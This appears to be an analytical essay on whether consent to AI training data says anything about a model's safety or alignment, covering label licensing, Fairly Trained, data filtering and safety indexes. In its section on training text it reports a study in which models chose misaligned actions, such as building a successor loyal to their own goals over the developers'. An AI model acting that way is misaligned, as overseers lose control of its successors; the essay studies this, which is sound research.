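Some employees in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* thought their own consent unnecessary because their company had paid for the work and owned it. That's reasonable for a programmer's code but harder to accept for an employee's face or voice, which a salary doesn't normally cover.

If a musician withdraws consent, a developer can delete the song from its data set, but the model's parameters still reflect what it learned from the song. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss a method called SISA that makes this influence easier to remove. In a simplified version, the developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove one song, it retrains only the model that learned from it, which takes at most about a twentieth of the original computation. But each model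 learns from only a twentieth of the data, which seriously limits systems that need a lot of it.

The French data protection authority recommends that developers retrain periodically to honour requests to delete personal data, unless this would be disproportionate. Retraining a leading model every month would be extremely expensive. But a developer can retire a model instead of removing works from it, as Suno is doing with its older ones. A contract could set an end date for each model and require the developer to leave withdrawn works out of the next one. The contract should also ban training the next model on the old one's output. Otherwise, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, a developer could keep the benefit of a catalogue without using the originals again.

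### A musician whose label licenses the catalogue

Suppose a singer signed with a record label in 2005 and gave it the rights to her recordings. In 2026 the label licenses its whole catalogue to the developer of a music generator.

An artist who signed with a label in 2005 hasn't given informed consent to AI training. Nobody could have described the product to her then, and a clause covering all future technologies would give the label legal power without informing her. She can't refuse if the licence covers the label's whole catalogue, and if the label does offer her a choice, she may worry that saying no will lose her its support. She also can't withdraw unless the label negotiated an end date or a right to remove songs. Cunningham (2026), in *AIM Ireland and other Industry bodies call for consent*, reports that 29 organisations representing songwriters have signed a letter calling for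 artists to have a say in AI deals.

It's less clear that the label is the wrong party to give consent. The singer sold her recordings for money and promotion, so if the deal was fair, the label has a good answer to the complaint that others are profiting from her work. But she sold particular performances, not the ability to produce new ones in her voice, so the label should at least get her agreement before it lets a generator imitate her. Other people also contributed to the recordings, including the songwriter, the producer and a session guitarist who may own no rights.

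Fairly Trained would count a record label's licence as consent if it explicitly covered training, though the singer might never hear about it. Fairly Trained says it focuses on consent because a rights holder who has to agree can also demand payment and credit. But the payment and credit may not reach the people who made the music. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) identifies the companies as Suno and Udio. The union says this broke its collective agreement with the labels. If it's right, the labels consented to the licences and kept money they owed the musicians.

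The writer Cory Doctorow, posting as pluralistic, expects this pattern to continue. He argues that media companies want control over training so they can get paid for AI models, not to prevent models that compete with creative workers. Smaller companies may be similar. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) reports that the AI company Sonilo's deal with the distributor Symphonic promises to compensate independent artists but leaves questions about their consent and creative control.

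The label's licence still has some moral value, because someone with authority over the recordings could have refused. But the label may not decide as its artists would. Suno may train on a Warner singer's recordings even if she objects. A Universal singer who wants to work with Suno has to wait for her label to reach a deal.

Fairly Trained could close much of this gap by requiring labels to show that they had asked their performers. Some performers would be hard to trace, especially session players on old recordings. But Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors, so a large catalogue alone is not a good excuse for failing to ask.

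## Whether consent to data use is evidence of safe and aligned AI

Even if a developer should ask before training on people's work, asking might reveal nothing else about its AI. Buyers could treat permission as a sign of safety for three reasons. Respecting creators' wishes might be part of alignment. A company that pays for data it could have taken might also be willing to spend money on safety. Models might also behave better when their training data came with permission. Each reason needs its own evidence, because a company with excellent motives could still build a model that deceives its users.

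### Consent as part of alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses one of the narrower definitions of alignment, intent alignment, under which an AI system should be trying to do what a human wants it to do. Suppose a developer scrapes a million novels against the novelists' wishes and builds a writing assistant that does exactly what its users ask. The assistant is aligned in this sense, even though the developer may have wronged the novelists, because the definition doesn't take their wishes into account.

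Other definitions of alignment include more people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts it as a failure of alignment if a system favours the AI agent, its user, its developer or society at the expense of another of the four. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes "social value alignment", which requires AI systems to follow principles that the people they affect widely endorse. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel presents alignment as the fair treatment of claims. He argues that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when it deals with several parties. An illustrator who objects to an image generator seems to have such a claim.

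But these definitions are mainly about how a system behaves, whereas consent is about how a developer built it. A generator trained on Greg Rutkowski's paintings without his permission could refuse every request for his style. He could still object to the training, but the generator would not imitate him against his wishes. Even a music generator licensed by a record label might imitate a singer who never agreed to be imitated.

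The two questions overlap most when a system acts on the same people whose data went into it. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling anyone, and used them for a facial recognition tool that police forces adopted. The tool can identify the people in those photographs. Even here, consent to training would solve only part of the problem. If Clearview had trained its software on photographs of paid volunteers and police then used it to match street camera footage with passport photographs, passers-by would have much the same objection to the surveillance.

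The narrow definition of alignment therefore excludes consent to data use, and the wider definitions include it only as a small part. Consent addresses one complaint from one group of affected people. An assistant that lied to its users would be badly misaligned even if every author whose work it was trained on had consented.

Companies can also choose a definition of alignment that flatters them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and that measurements of it are subjective at best. A company could accurately call its model "aligned with creators" while leaving out everyone else the model affects.

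### Consent as evidence of character

A developer that gives up free data for the sake of creators has accepted a loss to avoid harming other people, so it would be reasonable to expect it to delay a dangerous product for the same reason. The strength of this evidence depends on why other companies buy licences.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 30% of developers are careful about harming others, and 80% of the careful ones get permission for all their data. Some careless developers also get permission, because they fear lawsuits or already own a catalogue.

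chance that a licensed-only developer is careful = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × share of careless developers with permission)

| Careless developers with permission | Chance that a licensed-only developer is careful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the last row, careless developers get permission as often as careful ones, so a buyer learns nothing from whether a developer has permission. Real companies have many self-interested reasons to license data. Suno did so to settle a lawsuit, and some of the companies on Fairly Trained's list already had the material they needed. As courts make scraping riskier, more of the careless companies will buy licences, so a licence will become weaker evidence of good character.

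Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, but it also paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers on their safety practices in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3 (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta, which had also used pirate libraries, came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). That a company that had downloaded millions of pirated books came first is some evidence that care for authors and care about safety do not usually go together.

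Many people would dispute that Anthropic is a good example of a safe company. A statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24. Axios reports that the index's reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Someone who agrees with these critics could attribute both the pirated books and the weaker commitments to the same hurry.

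The ranking is still evidence against a close link between consent and safety, because it compares Anthropic with its competitors rather than with an ideal company. But nine companies are a small sample, and none of them trains only on licensed data, so the index can't show how a developer that did would score.

Some developers that advertise permitted data have also taken safety precautions. Getty left its news pictures out of its generator's training data to prevent fakes, even though this made the generator less useful. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, describes a method for finding prejudice in old texts. These are good signs, but each concerns one kind of harm. A buyer would also want test results for the finished model, such as how often an image generator produces sexual pictures of real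 people or how easily a voice model can clone a stranger. Fairly Trained's certification requirements cover data and don't include such tests.

Small media companies could reply that it's unfair to judge them by the standards for leading chatbots. A music generator can't help anyone make a biological weapon, so its developer has no reason to test for that. This is a good reply to the accusation that these companies neglect safety, but it also weakens the argument that they have shown good character, because they have never had to choose between delaying a dangerous model and losing a market worth billions. Their situation may change, as Moonvalley's did when it moved from licensed video to AI for robots. Its earlier purchases of film footage are weak evidence of how carefully it would test a machine that can injure someone.

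### What training text does to a model's behaviour

The data used early in a model's training can change what it knows and how it acts, even after later safety training. The claim that permitted data makes models behave better starts from this fact.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some, a program first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list of relevant biology words. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

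The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected only by existing post-training safety methods. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so filtering alone wouldn't be enough.

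The filter selected text by subject, regardless of permission. It would remove an openly licensed paper on virology and keep a recipe scraped from a blog whose owner objected. Selecting by licence could even have the opposite effect, because scientists often publish under open licences and the Common Pile therefore contains a lot of scientific research. A model trained on it might learn more virology than one trained on the same amount of ordinary web text.

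Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. They speculate that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove. If they are right, a model trained on a licensed library with nothing offensive in it wouldn't necessarily behave well.

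Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied habits directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. A language model told to act as an AI assistant predicts what such an assistant would do, and it may base that prediction on stories and articles about AI. The researchers trained four models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and varied only the text about AI. They gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

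| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than removing text, although they made up only about 1% of the total. The difference remained after all four models had gone through the same later training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

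The experiment tested small models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. It is still good evidence that the content of early training text matters. The best-behaved model did well without permission for its training data, which consisted of scraped web text and millions of documents written by other AI models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both sources would fail Fairly Trained's requirements.

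A licensed-only developer could use the same method if it paid people to write the examples. The model with good examples saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate for typing at the minimum wage was $1.6 billion per trillion tokens:

5.5 billion tokens × $1.6 billion per trillion tokens = $8.8 million

Good writers would cost more, and a larger model would probably need more examples, but some developers could afford it. Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of the model's main training produced most of the benefit.

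Neither experiment varied permission while keeping the text the same, and there would be little point in doing so, because a novel contains the same words whether or not its author signed a contract. Permission can affect a model's behaviour only indirectly, by changing which works a developer gets or what people write when they know a model will learn from it.

### Old prejudices and missing news

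A developer that uses only public domain text gets a lot of old books and newspapers. Most texts in the version of Common Corpus that Arnett and colleagues studied came from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The researchers took two million samples, in nine languages, from 13 of the corpus's collections. They had a language model rate each sample from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A score of 1 meant the text implied a prejudice, and a score of 3 meant it openly promoted hatred or the superiority of one group.

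Violence was the most common problem, partly because the model was highly sensitive to any description of it. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of samples scored above 0, though 5% of the 250,000 samples from American newspapers would still be 12,500. The ratings are approximate, since the researchers checked the method against human ratings of only 15 passages. Because they rated only public domain collections, the figures don't show whether old text is worse than text from the modern web.

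But prejudice in old texts can be harder to remove. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing filter designed for web text, but it gave passages higher toxicity scores if they had many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words also worked badly. In one collection of historical newspapers, a word that such lists treat as an insult always referred to a female dog. The lists can also miss prejudice, because an encyclopedia from 1880 can rank the world's peoples in scholarly prose without using a banned word.

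The researchers trained their own filter, called Celadon, to recognise this kind of text. They propose keeping mildly prejudiced passages with a warning and having an AI model rewrite the worst ones. Under Fairly Trained's rule on synthetic data, a developer who used the rewritten passages would need to know what data the rewriting model was trained on. The people who wrote the original books are dead, so they cannot consent to the training or object to the rewriting.

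Respecting opt-outs affects the mix differently, because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, as Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found. The model that Fan and colleagues trained on opt-out-compliant data was worse at resisting deliberately falsified facts. Longpre and colleagues note that owners refuse for reasons such as copyright, privacy and the hope of selling access. Those reasons give no grounds to expect the remaining text to be especially good for a model's behaviour.

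Newton-Rex blames the scrapers for this loss. In Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*, he says that unlicensed training is gradually closing the web, which harms new AI companies as well as readers. He may be right about the cause, but a developer that respects opt-outs today still has to train without those sites, though it can regain reputable news by buying licences. Relying on permission can therefore leave a model with more old prejudice, or reduce or increase the amount of reliable news it learns from, depending on how the developer obtains its data.

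### What people do when they know they are training AI

Permission might also change the data, because people may behave differently once they know that a model will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player accepts, both get their share; if not, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair.

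The researchers ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. They told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These participants acted to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never play against it and so couldn't benefit. They behaved the same way in a later round, when the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train anything.

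The sums were only $1 to $6, so participants gave up little money by acting on principle. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons, and Kool said that they might simply have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers (quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*). Three further experiments in Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) fit his explanation. Participants could earn more, both immediately and later, by teaching the AI to accept unfair offers. They still rejected the offers, which suggests that they acted more on intuition than on calculation.

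None of these results separates knowing about the training from agreeing to it. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) separated the two by giving some participants a choice about whether to take part in AI training, and some the option to read how it would use their data. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a short one.

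Clicking "yes" therefore seems to have had no effect on the data. Reading the information may have had an effect, but participants chose whether to read it, and people who read such notices may already care more about fairness. A stronger experiment would randomly require some participants to read the information and answer questions about it.

These findings matter for data that people produce after they learn about the training, such as commissioned writing, ratings of a chatbot's answers and conversations that users agree to share, but not for a 1995 novel that a publisher licensed last year. Even for new data, the effect could be good or bad. Participants in the game tried to teach fairness, but Treiman warns that "other people might have different agendas". An illustrator who resents AI could agree to label pictures and then mislabel them. Data from people who act more fairly than usual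 would also give misleading results to a developer that wants to predict how people really bargain.

### When a data label looks like a safety label

Companies use the word "safe" for several unrelated things. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. The index doesn't measure consent to data use, so a model trained only on pirated books could score well.

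| Label or score | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly Trained's certificate | Permission for the training data | How the model behaves |
| Adobe's "commercially safe" | The customer's legal risk | Whether the model can cause other harm |
| Artificial Analysis' safety index | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Where the training data came from |
| Future of Life Institute's index | How a company manages risk | How safely a particular model performs |

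A school that sees "ethically trained" on an image generator might assume that pupils can't use it to make humiliating pictures of each other. The developer benefits from this impression even though it hasn't made that claim. Researchers could measure how common the mistake is by showing buyers the same product with and without a data certificate and asking how likely it is to refuse a harmful request. If the certificate raised their estimates, certifiers would have a good reason to print a warning on it that the model's behaviour isn't covered.

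### What outsiders can check

Provenance records do help safety work by letting outsiders examine what a model learned from. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None has given precise details of what it removed, how much, how it did so or how it judged the result, so readers have to trust the developers. Anyone who doubts a claim about the Common Pile can download it and count the virology papers or run Celadon over the old books.

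Outsiders can inspect training data if it is published, whether or not anyone consented to its use. DCLM, the web text used in both *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining*, was scraped but is public. An open licence helps because it lets a developer share the text without risking a lawsuit. Other licensing contracts often forbid sharing, so a model trained on licensed material can be as hard to inspect as one trained on scraped text. Developers may also withhold data for safety reasons, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they released their models but not the documents they had filtered out.

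A promise about data is also more specific than most promises about safety, and one document or one former employee can prove it false. When Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on Midjourney's images, customers could compare that with what Adobe had told them. A company that promises to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous decides for itself what counts as too dangerous, and it can rewrite the promise before having to keep it.

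If a developer opened its records to auditors every year, and they found each time that it had told the truth, this would be better evidence of its character than the licences are. It would be evidence of honesty about data, and a regulator could reasonably give it some weight when deciding how closely to check the developer's safety tests.
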